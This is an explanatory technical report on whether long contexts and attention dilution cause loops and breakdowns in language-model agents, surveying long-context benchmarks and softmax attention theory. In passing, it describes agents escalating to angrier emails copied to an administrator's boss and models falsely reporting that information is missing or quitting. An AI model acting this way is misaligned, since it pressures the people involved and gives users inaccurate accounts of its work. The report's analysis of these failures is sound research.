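# Context length and attention dilution as causes of loops and breakdowns in AI agents

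## How an agent's context grows, and what a breakdown looks like

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and lets the model take actions such as searching files, running commands, looking things up on the web or sending messages. Writing and repairing software is one of the main uses. Some tasks need five or six actions and some need hundreds, and on the long ones agents sometimes stop making progress. An agent may repeatedly run the same failed command, lose track of what it was doing, send increasingly angry emails, or declare the task impossible and quit.

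A popular explanation for loops and breakdowns in AI agents is the amount of text the model has to read. An agent's record of its own work grows with every action, and models tend to use long texts less well than short ones, a measured decline that researchers call context rot. One proposed mechanism is attention dilution. A model gives each piece of its input a weight when it works out what to write next, and with more text, each relevant piece may get a smaller share of the total weight. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than it looks, for reasons that depend on how an agent runs.

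### The agent cycle

Large language models (LLMs) read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each request has to include all the information the model needs: the instructions, the history so far and the results of earlier actions. This text is called the context. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles the context, sends it to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

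Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes Ark, a small coding agent he built to document how such programs work. Its central loop is simple and takes 18 lines of code. The harness sends the context to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as "read this file". The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the record, builds a new context and sends that. This repeats until the model calls "finish" or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds. A step is one action together with its result, and a run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last.

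*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a typical short run. An agent looking for a bug in a login system searches the authentication files, searches some utility files, reads one file from each group, writes a fix and runs the tests. Then it tries a different fix and runs the tests again. By that last step, the context holds the search results, both files, the first test report and the abandoned first fix. The model reads all of this again to decide what to do next.

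Some harnesses send less than the full history. Ark includes only the four most recent steps and a short list of the files and searches already covered. Others replace older history with a summary when space runs low, which engineers call compaction. But common research harnesses remove nothing by default, a method that Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) call full-history accumulation in *You don't need long context*.

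### The window, and how much of it works

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it accepts. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains the company's coding agent, says that the limit covers input and output together. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds the standing instructions, every message, every tool result, the tool descriptions and the model's own output, including its reasoning.

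*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) records that GPT-4 Turbo had a context window of 128,000 tokens in November 2023. A 2026 comparison by Belcak and colleagues covers windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. They put *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000, so the older window could hold *Gatsby* about twice, while the largest newer ones could hold all of *War and Peace*.

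Suppose an agent with a 128,000-token window starts from a prompt of 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500 tokens of tool calls and results. After *n* steps the context holds

2,000 + 1,500*n* tokens,

which comes to exactly 128,000 at *n* = 84. There is no room for an 85th step. With a window of a million tokens the same agent could go on for 665 steps.

The model also rereads the old material at every step, so its total input grows much faster than its context. Over the 84 steps it reads about 5.4 million tokens, though never more than 128,000 at once. When a paper gives the size of a run, the figure may be this running total rather than the length of the context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem for the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next on a set of software tasks. That model's window is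 about 262,000 tokens, so the 8 million presumably counts the same text many times.

A model receives all the text that fits in its context window, but it may not use all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a small example in which guidance from a system prompt was still in the window twenty turns later but appeared nowhere in the model's stated reasoning. The model may still have used the guidance, since stated reasoning can leave things out. Effective context length is therefore a separate quantity from window size. It is the length up to which a model still performs near its short-input level on a specified test.

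The words "on a stated test" matter because researchers set different thresholds. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares every model with the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses the longest input on which a model keeps above 85% of its own short-input score.

A model that scores 96 on short inputs and 84 at 64,000 tokens would pass a relative test at that length, because it stays above 85% of its short-input score (81.6), but it would fail a test with a fixed bar of 85. A weaker model that drops from 70 to 65 would fail the fixed test even on short inputs, though it loses very little as the input grows. Effective context length therefore depends on the test as well as the model, unlike the context window, and a figure from one test is only a limited guide to how an agent will perform on a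 different kind of work.

### What counts as a breakdown

An agent can fail without breaking down. In one test task, Valente had Ark rename a function, and it missed some of the places that used the old name. The patch was wrong, but the agent worked sensibly to the end. A breakdown is a lasting change from coherent work, correct or not, to looping, incoherence, escalation or quitting.

Every agent runs in a loop, so the word needs a narrower definition here. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats the ordinary cycle as harmless as long as an effective bound covers it, and reserves "infinite agentic loop" for a cycle without one, which is a fault in the software around the model. But even with a working limit, an agent can make the same search sixty times before it is cut off. The limit caps the cost of the run but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. To explain why agents stop making progress,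 this report uses "loop" to mean the repetition of an action or a text that adds nothing new, whether or not anything ends it.

The smallest kind of loop occurs within a single reply. For example, the model writes that it should check the configuration file first, then repeats that sentence until the reply reaches its length limit, without ever making a tool call.

Repeated tool calls stretch over several steps. For example, an agent searches for "auth bug", gets no results, and runs the same search again. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counts a call as repeated when the agent invokes the same tool with identical arguments. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has a narrower category, which covers only rerunning a failed action without any meaningful change. An agent that runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again, as it should,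 has repeated a call under the first definition but not the second.

A tool call is malformed when it doesn't follow the format the harness expects. Ark expects each reply to contain a thought, an action and the action's input, and Valente reports that models sometimes leave out the action or answer in free prose. They may also add an "observation" field, which only the harness should fill in with the tool's output. Ark asks for a correction once and then ends the run. A single malformed call is an error, which becomes a breakdown when the agent can no longer produce a usable call.

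Another kind of breakdown is escalation, in which an agent's messages grow more urgent although nothing has happened in the meantime except its own emails. For example, an agent waiting for an administrator to grant it access to a server might send a polite reminder, then a message marked urgent, then a "final notice" copied to the administrator's boss. A check for identical actions would miss this because every message is new.

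Agents can also break down by giving up, as when a database query times out twice and the agent reports that the data doesn't exist. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) separates "early abandonment", where an agent stops early or returns an invalid answer, from "ineffective continuation", where it keeps calling tools intensively and never recovers. Giving up is harder to score than the other forms of breakdown because it can be the right decision if the task is impossible.

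A cause of one of these breakdowns need not cause the others. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes agents that receive an explicit error such as "product not found" and fail to adapt. Such an agent may retry with the same bad inputs, give up, or tell the user to try later, so the same trigger can lead to quite different behaviour. If a model repeats a call because its context is already full of that call, this would explain further repetition but not why an agent gives up. If malformed calls appear because the formatting rules now lie 100,000 tokens back, the furious email to the administrator's boss would still need another explanation, because it was sent through a well-formed tool call.

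### Three explanations that fit the same run

Take the 84-step run again, and assume that one step in six fails.

| Steps taken | Tokens in context | Failures met |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 36 | 56,000 | 6 |
| 60 | 92,000 | 10 |
| 84 | 128,000 | 14 |

Say the agent starts to loop at step 60, when it has 92,000 tokens in its context and has met ten failures. Steps, tokens and failures all rise together in the table, so the late breakdown could have come from any of the three. An engineer who looks at the log may well conclude that the context got too long.

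On the length account, agents break down because the context has grown too long for the model to use well, so breakdowns should come at similar token counts regardless of the number of steps. On the steps account, each action that depends on earlier ones can go wrong and spoil later ones, so breakdowns should track the number of dependent steps, regardless of text length. On the failures account, failed actions and errors accumulate and push the agent off course, so breakdowns should follow a build-up of failures, whether early or late.

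The predictions differ once the proportions change. If tool outputs shrink so that each step adds only 500 tokens, the context doesn't reach 92,000 tokens until step 180, which is when the length account predicts a breakdown. The steps account still predicts one around step 60, when the context holds just 32,000 tokens. If each step adds 1,500 tokens again but half of the steps fail, the failures account predicts a breakdown at step 20, when the tenth failure occurs.

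These cut-offs are sharper than anything claimed in the accounts. Anthropic, which proposes a version of the length account, describes a gradual decline in performance rather than a sudden drop. The risk would then rise as the context fills, with no particular token count at which breakdowns begin.

On the steps account, long runs would break down more often even if the risk per step stayed constant, because they have more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, the chance of 84 clean steps in a row is about 43%, even though step 80 is no riskier than step 5. So a finding that long runs break down more often than short ones can't by itself show that anything gets worse along the way.

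One problem with the failures account is that failures are hard to count. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that a single failed step can cascade into later symptoms, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* separates original faults from those that follow from an earlier mistake. Ten failures in a log may therefore all come from one fault. Failures also do harm in different ways. A file that the agent has corrupted stays corrupted whatever the model reads next, while bad reasoning does its harm by staying in the context, where Li and colleagues argue that it anchors everything that comes after it. Blaming a breakdown on bad reasoning is therefore partly a claim about the context, though about its content rather than its length.

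The three quantities are also causally linked. A failed command adds its error message to the context and leads to a retry, which is another step. If a longer context in turn makes the next failure more likely, the causes reinforce each other, and more than one explanation could be right about the same run. Telling the explanations apart requires runs in which the quantities don't rise together, or a statistical comparison that holds two of them fixed while the third varies.

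## How much accuracy models lose as inputs get longer

Researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with a short text and once with a long text that contains the same answer, and compare the scores. This mostly separates the effect of length from the effects of steps and failures, because the model takes no actions and meets no errors, and the amount of text is the main thing that changes. Much of the evidence for context rot comes from tests like this.

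### From easy needles to harder ones

The simplest test of long-context accuracy is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts one odd sentence (the needle) into a long set of unrelated essays (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The test is easy because the question usually shares key words with the needle. By 2024, models with long context windows scored close to 100%, which made those windows look more useful than they were.

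In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position of information in the input affects accuracy. They gave models a real search question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Accuracy was highest when it was at the very start or end and lower in between. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 88.3% right when it saw only the correct passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. With the correct passage in the middle of 20 or 30, it could do worse than with none. Liu and colleagues consider a model's use of long context robust if its scores at the best and worst positions are nearly the same. They don't define an effective context length.

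Models don't always do worst on text in the middle of the input. *HELMET* (2024) tests inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at six depths, and reports that models generally did best on the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better on the middle than on the start. An agent's original instructions sit at the start of its context, so the agent would be more likely to miss them under this pattern than under the one Liu and colleagues found.

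The 13 tasks in RULER, a test suite by Hsieh and colleagues, include harder work such as following a chain of variables that refer to one another or finding the most common words in a list. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it scores above a fixed threshold of 85.6%, set by Llama 2 7B. Developers claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens for all 17 models tested, but only ten passed the threshold at that length, and only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed it at 128,000. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and its effective length was 64,000, half its window.

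One model in that study, Yi-34B, also failed in a way that looks more like an agent's loop than a wrong answer does. The prompt for the common-words task included a worked example. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's output was text copied from that example, though it didn't copy at all on short inputs. Two other models did the same, but most models copied less or not at all.

NoLiMa, by Modarressi and colleagues, removes the key words shared by the question and the needle. A typical question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Even though each model is compared only with itself, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a window of a million tokens, has an effective length of only 16,000 tokens on this test.

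### Eighteen models and four ways to change the text

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their company, Chroma, published the report on 14 July 2025. Chroma sells retrieval software, which developers use to pick out the few passages a model needs, so it benefits if readers conclude that long contexts work badly. But the company released the study's code, and the more interesting results compare texts of the same length, so its commercial interest is less likely to have biased them.

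The main experiments kept the needle and the question fixed and changed only the haystack. Hong and colleagues built haystacks of eight lengths from either essays by the investor Paul Graham or a collection of research papers, and placed the needle at eleven positions. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human graders on more than 99% of a sample.

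They first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. For each topic they wrote eight needles that answered the same question, some in nearly the same words and some more loosely, and used software to score how similar each was to the question in meaning. On short inputs, the stronger models could handle the loose matches. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for the loose matches than for the close ones. So a model can pass a test at 100,000 tokens and still miss relevant information at that length if its wording is different enough from the question's. The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment, unlike in the Wikipedia test.

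The next experiment added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle was a classmate's advice to write every week. One distractor gave advice from a college professor instead, and another gave a classmate's advice that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger on longer inputs. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

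A context containing distractors is probably closer to an agent's situation than a pile of essays is. An agent that has edited a file three times has three old versions of it in its context, along with test reports that are no longer true. These are all distractors, and the agent creates more of them as it works.

Hong and colleagues found that models did better, on average across all 18 tested, when the sentences of the haystack were shuffled so that the text no longer made sense. This is surprising, since a needle might be expected to stand out more in a well-ordered essay. The researchers offer no firm explanation, but length can't explain the difference, because the shuffled and unshuffled texts contain the same sentences. The effect of similarity between the needle and its haystack was less clear. Needles on an unrelated topic were easier to find in the Graham essays, but in the research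 papers the topic hardly mattered.

Hong and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, with 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, though it did. An agent that did this during a task would report that information was missing when it was already in its context, which is one form of giving up.

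### Copying a long string of words

The same report includes a test in which the output grows with the input. The prompt repeats one word, with a single odd word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among hundreds of copies of "apple". The model has to reproduce the text exactly. Prompts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and the test used seven pairs of words, each with 1,090 combinations of prompt length and odd-word position. The score depends on how many small edits are needed to turn the model's output into the correct text.

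Accuracy fell with length in every model, and some of the output stopped being an attempt at the task.

| Model | Malformed output or refusal | Where it typically began | Tasks not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Comments on the text, sometimes with no copy after them | 2,500 words | 2.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | Short refusals | About 2,500 words | 2.55% |
| Gemini models | Words and fragments that weren't in the prompt | 500 to 750 words | No figure |
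| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated text | About 5,000 words | 4.21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Empty replies from a content filter | No figure | 60.29% |

Hong and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo and left other models' non-attempts out of the accuracy scores, so the scores understate how often the models failed. The percentages are also averages over all lengths. A little over a quarter of the prompts had 5,000 words or more. If all of Qwen3-8B's non-attempts were on these longer prompts, it failed to attempt about 15% of them.

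Length doesn't account for every refusal. Claude Opus 4 refused one 25-word prompt on the grounds that copying text exactly might involve copyrighted material. Errors also didn't always grow steadily with length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words on prompts of 50 to 250 words, about the right number at 500, and too few on longer prompts.

Some of the failures are loops. As the prompts got longer, models often kept writing the repeated word until they hit the output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given 2,500 words of "golden", produced a long run of the syllable "le". Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given 5,000 words of the same prompt and wrote that it was going to take a break, wasn't in the mood and might go to the beach. It then wrote nearly the same sentences repeatedly.

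This is the closest any of these tests comes to a breakdown, but it's weak evidence about agents. The model has to copy a prompt that is almost entirely repetition, so if it gets stuck repeating itself, it may be responding to the content rather than the length. A 5,000-word prompt of ordinary prose might have caused no trouble. The output also grows with the input, so by the end of a long copy the context has roughly doubled and the model has generated thousands of tokens, any of which could have been wrong.

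### Does length do harm without distraction?

In most of these tests, the extra text might lower accuracy only because it makes the answer harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out this explanation. They took short problems that models could already solve, split each into the evidence and the question, and inserted filler between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming problems, and adding up three numbers from a list of fifty.

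Du and colleagues checked whether the models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite it, counting a single wrong character as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same as with no filler, but its accuracy on those problems dropped from 63.2% to 39%. Mistral 7B still recited the list of numbers correctly 99% of the time, but its accuracy at adding three of them fell from 68% to 2%.

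To make the filler less distracting, they first replaced the essays with blank spaces. In a separate experiment, they put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model attended only to the evidence and the question, which were further apart than usual. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

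| Model and task | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, adding numbers | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
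| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Essays did the most harm in six of the eight rows, so distraction matters. But every row also shows a loss with masked filler, which is hard to explain by attention dilution alone, because a model can't spread its attention over text it can't see. Masking still leaves the distance between the evidence and the question, and Du and colleagues suspect that models pick up a bias towards certain positions in training. Putting the spaces before the evidence removes that distance, but then the model can attend to 30,000 blanks. None of the experiments removes both the distance and the visible filler, so they don't quite isolate the "length alone" of the paper's title. The losses may instead come from two separate problems that both accompany length.

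The experiments also do not fully support the "perfect retrieval" in the title. Mistral's recitation of the multiple-choice problems got 28.9 points worse at 30,000 tokens. More importantly, the models recited the evidence in one request and solved the problem in another, and a model that can recite a passage when asked may still fail to use it when it is only asked to solve the problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues the opposite and avoids this gap by requiring models to give an answer and cite the sentence that supports it, in a NoLiMa-style text of up to a million characters.

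Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and Mistral's score on the mathematics problems with no filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across their experiments. Random variation could therefore easily explain a loss of five points, but not a loss of fifty.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, about 3 in programming and 1 on multiple choice, and it still added numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 did slightly better in mathematics with the spaces than without them. Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so I would not attribute the drop to lost reasoning ability.

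Refusals or answers in a form the scoring didn't accept probably account for part of the fall. Claude's results on two of the other tasks also match each other to the decimal at every length, which suggests a mistake in the published figures.

Shortening the input recovered much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from that copy alone, in a new request. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had lost less accuracy, and its largest improvement on RULER's question-answering tasks was 4 points. The method only works if the model copies out the right text, which is easier when the evidence is in one block than when it is scattered through an agent's history.

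### The gap between window and effective length

GPT-4 could use half of its context window by RULER's standard, and GPT-4.1 could use less than 2% of its window by NoLiMa's. The lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 is worse, because NoLiMa is a harder test and GPT-4.1's window is about eight times as large. With a larger window, the part a model can't use can grow even while the model improves.

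None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026, so they can't show how much accuracy those models still lose on long inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives newer NoLiMa scores, but for two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4%. A change to how the model handles token positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but it still lost about half of its accuracy at the longer length.

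The best current models probably do better. Large commercial models lost far less accuracy than small open ones in the filler experiments, and Hsieh and colleagues found that the largest of three Yi models held up better than the smallest, although both had been trained on equally long texts. But newer models don't always do better than older ones. In the word-copying test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than later Claude models on outputs within its limit. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also did worse than older Claude models on the full chat histories, because they declined to answer more often.

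### From a wrong answer to a loop

An agent can keep working past its model's effective length. The example agent from earlier, which adds 1,500 tokens per step, would pass GPT-4.1's effective length of 16,000 tokens on its tenth step, but agents often work for far longer than that, as Qwen3-Coder-Next does on software tasks. Most steps don't require the model to connect a museum to a city across a whole book, and many depend mainly on the last result. According to *HELMET*, needle tests don't reliably predict scores even on other long-input tasks, which are more like needle tests than an agent's work is.

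These tests also stop after one answer, while an agent sees the result of its answer. If it opens the wrong file, it can notice and open another. Lower accuracy would then make the run longer without stopping its progress. Most of the haystacks also contain text that someone else wrote and that is unrelated to the task, whereas an agent reads its own earlier decisions.

Context rot could plausibly cause an agent to repeat a call. For example, an agent might run a search at step 5, fail to find the result in its context at step 60, and run the search again. The new result is then at the end of the context, where models usually find information most easily. If failing to find the old result were the only problem, the agent should use the new one and move on. For the agent to run sixty identical searches in a row, the model would have to keep failing to use a result it had just received, or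 the repeated searches would have to make another one more likely.

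## How attention spreads out over a long input

Attention dilution is one proposed cause of context rot. It comes from the way a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, weights each part of its input.

### Scores, exponentials and weights

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most layers contain several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information relevant to the current token, the key represents the kind of information available from an earlier token, and the value is the information that the head passes on. To score each earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, number by number, and adds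 up the products.

The head then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the average of the three tokens' values, weighted by these numbers.

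An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. The weights always add up to one, so each new token takes its share from the others. Suppose a context of *n* tokens contains one relevant token, which scores 8 more than all the others, and the others all score the same. Its weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + *n* − 1), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Tokens in context | Weight of the relevant token | Lead it would need to hold half the weight |
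|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

The relevant token's score is the same in every row. The token gets half the attention weight only when the exponential of its score equals the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. Its score must therefore exceed the others by about ln *n*, the natural logarithm of the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required gap.

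Distractors dilute attention more than ordinary tokens do. A distractor that scores 2 less than the relevant token takes as much weight as 403 ordinary tokens. Suppose the 1,000-token context holds three outdated versions of a file, each represented by one token that scores 1 less than the current version. The current version's weight drops from 0.75 to 0.41. Without the outdated versions, the context would have to grow to about 4,300 tokens to lower the weight as much. This fits the experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which a few distractors lowered accuracy in a haystack of fixed length.

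### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this kind of dilution is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two fixed limits, however long the input gets. Call the distance between the limits the spread, δ. Softmax can also divide every score by a number called the temperature, θ, which has to be above zero and is normally 1. Then every token's weight lies between two bounds:

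exp(−δ/θ) / *n* ≤ weight ≤ exp(δ/θ) / *n*.

A token's attention weight is its exponential divided by the sum of all *n* tokens' exponentials. The token's exponential is at most that of the upper limit, and the sum is at least *n* times the exponential of the lower limit, which gives an upper bound on the weight. Swapping the two limits gives a lower bound. Both bounds are proportional to 1/*n*, so every weight shrinks at that rate as the input grows.

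The theorem shows that the scores in a transformer have such limits. It assumes that the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary, that the temperature is above zero, and that the network consists of softmax attention and continuous feedforward layers, which process each token separately. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of starting lists, so their numbers are bounded. A continuous layer turns bounded numbers into bounded numbers, and a weighted average can't go outside the range of what it averages. By induction, queries and keys stay bounded in every layer, and so do their products, the scores. The lemma therefore applies to every head, so for any positive weight, however small, there is an input length beyond which every token's weight is smaller.

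The theorem doesn't apply to a model that breaks one of its conditions. With a temperature of zero, a head gives all its weight to the top-scoring token. Veličković and colleagues warn against making this change to a model that has already been trained, because on long inputs the wrong token may have the top score. Some models subtract a penalty from each token's score, and the penalty grows with the token's distance. Scores then have no lower limit, and recent tokens can keep their weight however much text precedes them.

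The theorem does not establish how long the input has to be for dilution to occur. To estimate this, the researchers gave two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread in every head. The average was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At a spread of 5.7, even a token that scores above all others by the full spread gets only 7% of the weight at 4,000 tokens. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would let a single token hold 72% of the weight in a context of a million tokens. In Gemma 7B it was 32.7, enough to make dilution negligible at any length in use today. These are best cases, reached only if every other token scores at the bottom of the range. Dilution is certain at some length, but it may still never matter in a real model's sharpest heads, which are the ones that look up single facts.

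Veličković and colleagues also trained a tiny network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set, using training sets of up to 16 items. As the sets grew, its attention weights spread out and its accuracy fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were too even raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14%. Part of the drop is probably because the task itself gets harder, since the second-largest item gets closer to the largest when more items come from the same range of values.

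### Attention that can ignore tokens

Entropy is a common measure of how far attention has spread. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the attention weights *p*. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* tokens have equal weight. In the worked example, entropy is a third of its maximum at 1,000 tokens, 83% at 10,000 and 98% at 100,000. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that under softmax with bounded scores, this fraction approaches 100% as the input grows.

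One proposal is to replace softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets anything negative to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to one. Larger values of the parameter α tend to produce more zeros, and as α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax. At α = 2 each nonzero weight is just the score minus the threshold, so scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 give a threshold of 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If *s* tokens score above the threshold, the entropy of the attention weights can't exceed ln *s*, even if the context holds a million other tokens.

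Top-*k* attention, a blunter method, applies softmax to only the *k* best-scoring tokens or blocks of tokens, which limits entropy to the logarithm of the number of tokens kept. Scalable-Softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, keeps softmax over all tokens but multiplies their scores by *c* ln *n*, where *c* is a constant that the model learns. The relevant token's lead of Δ then grows with the input, and its weight becomes roughly 1 / (1 + *n*^(1 − *c*Δ)). This weight does not shrink as the input grows if *c*Δ is above 1, and it shrinks more slowly than with ordinary softmax if *c*Δ is below 1.

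The table applies each method to the worked example, with a lead of 8 and a million tokens.

| Method | Tokens that get any weight | Upper limit on entropy | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | All *n* | ln *n* | 0.003 |
| α-entmax, α = 2 | Those above the threshold (*s*) | ln *s* | 1 |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 256 | The best *k* | ln *k* | 0.92 |
| Log-*n* scaling, *c* = 0.2 | All *n* | ln *n* | Above 0.99 |

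The example favors the alternatives to softmax because the relevant token scores well above the others. If a fixed fraction of all tokens exceeds the α-entmax threshold, α-entmax also spreads attention out as the input grows. If the relevant token falls below the threshold or just misses the top *k*, the head gives it zero weight, whereas softmax would give it a small one. In an agent, that token could be part of the record of a past action.

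In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out two more weaknesses of top-*k* selection. It selects the same number of blocks for every query, regardless of how many the query needs. Training also can't directly improve the selection step, because small changes to a block's score usually don't affect whether it is selected. Their method uses α-entmax to choose a variable number of blocks, then applies softmax within them. They report about the same accuracy as full attention while skipping 75% of the attention computation.

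Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on inputs of 64 tokens and tested them on inputs a thousand times as long. Models using an adjustable version of α-entmax still recalled the right item 95.3% of the time. This result shows how well the mechanism can work on an artificial task in a model built around it.

### Dilution in a million tokens of documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, looked for dilution inside a working language model. They retrained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as a search tool named BlockSearch. It reads a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question, and should output the code of the document that best answers the question (the gold document). They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000. For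 MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, 10,000 documents come to about 950,000 tokens.

The design removes some other effects of length. Each document's tokens can attend only to that document, so its keys and values don't depend on the rest of the collection. Position numbers restart with each document, so they stay within the range used in training. Positions outside that range are a separate source of trouble on long inputs.

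Gollapudi and colleagues compared BlockSearch with a dense retriever built from the same Qwen model. A dense retriever turns each document and each question into a single list of numbers, then compares the question's list with each document's list separately. It doesn't divide attention weight among the documents, so this kind of dilution can't affect it. The table gives the percentage of 400 MS MARCO questions for which each system returned the right document. The last two columns show results for versions of BlockSearch with changes meant to counter dilution.

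| Documents | Dense retriever | BlockSearch | With log-*n* scaling | With a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 2,500 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| 5,000 | 38.5 | 18.8 | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 18.8 |

BlockSearch's accuracy collapses, but the dense retriever also loses most of its accuracy. The full collection contains 24 documents per question that only look relevant, while the small collections contain few of these, so the task gets harder as well as longer. The gap between the two systems is therefore a better guide to the harm from dilution than BlockSearch's total drop in accuracy. The gap is much wider on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two documents. With 10,000 documents, the dense retriever scored 79.5% and BlockSearch 0.5%.

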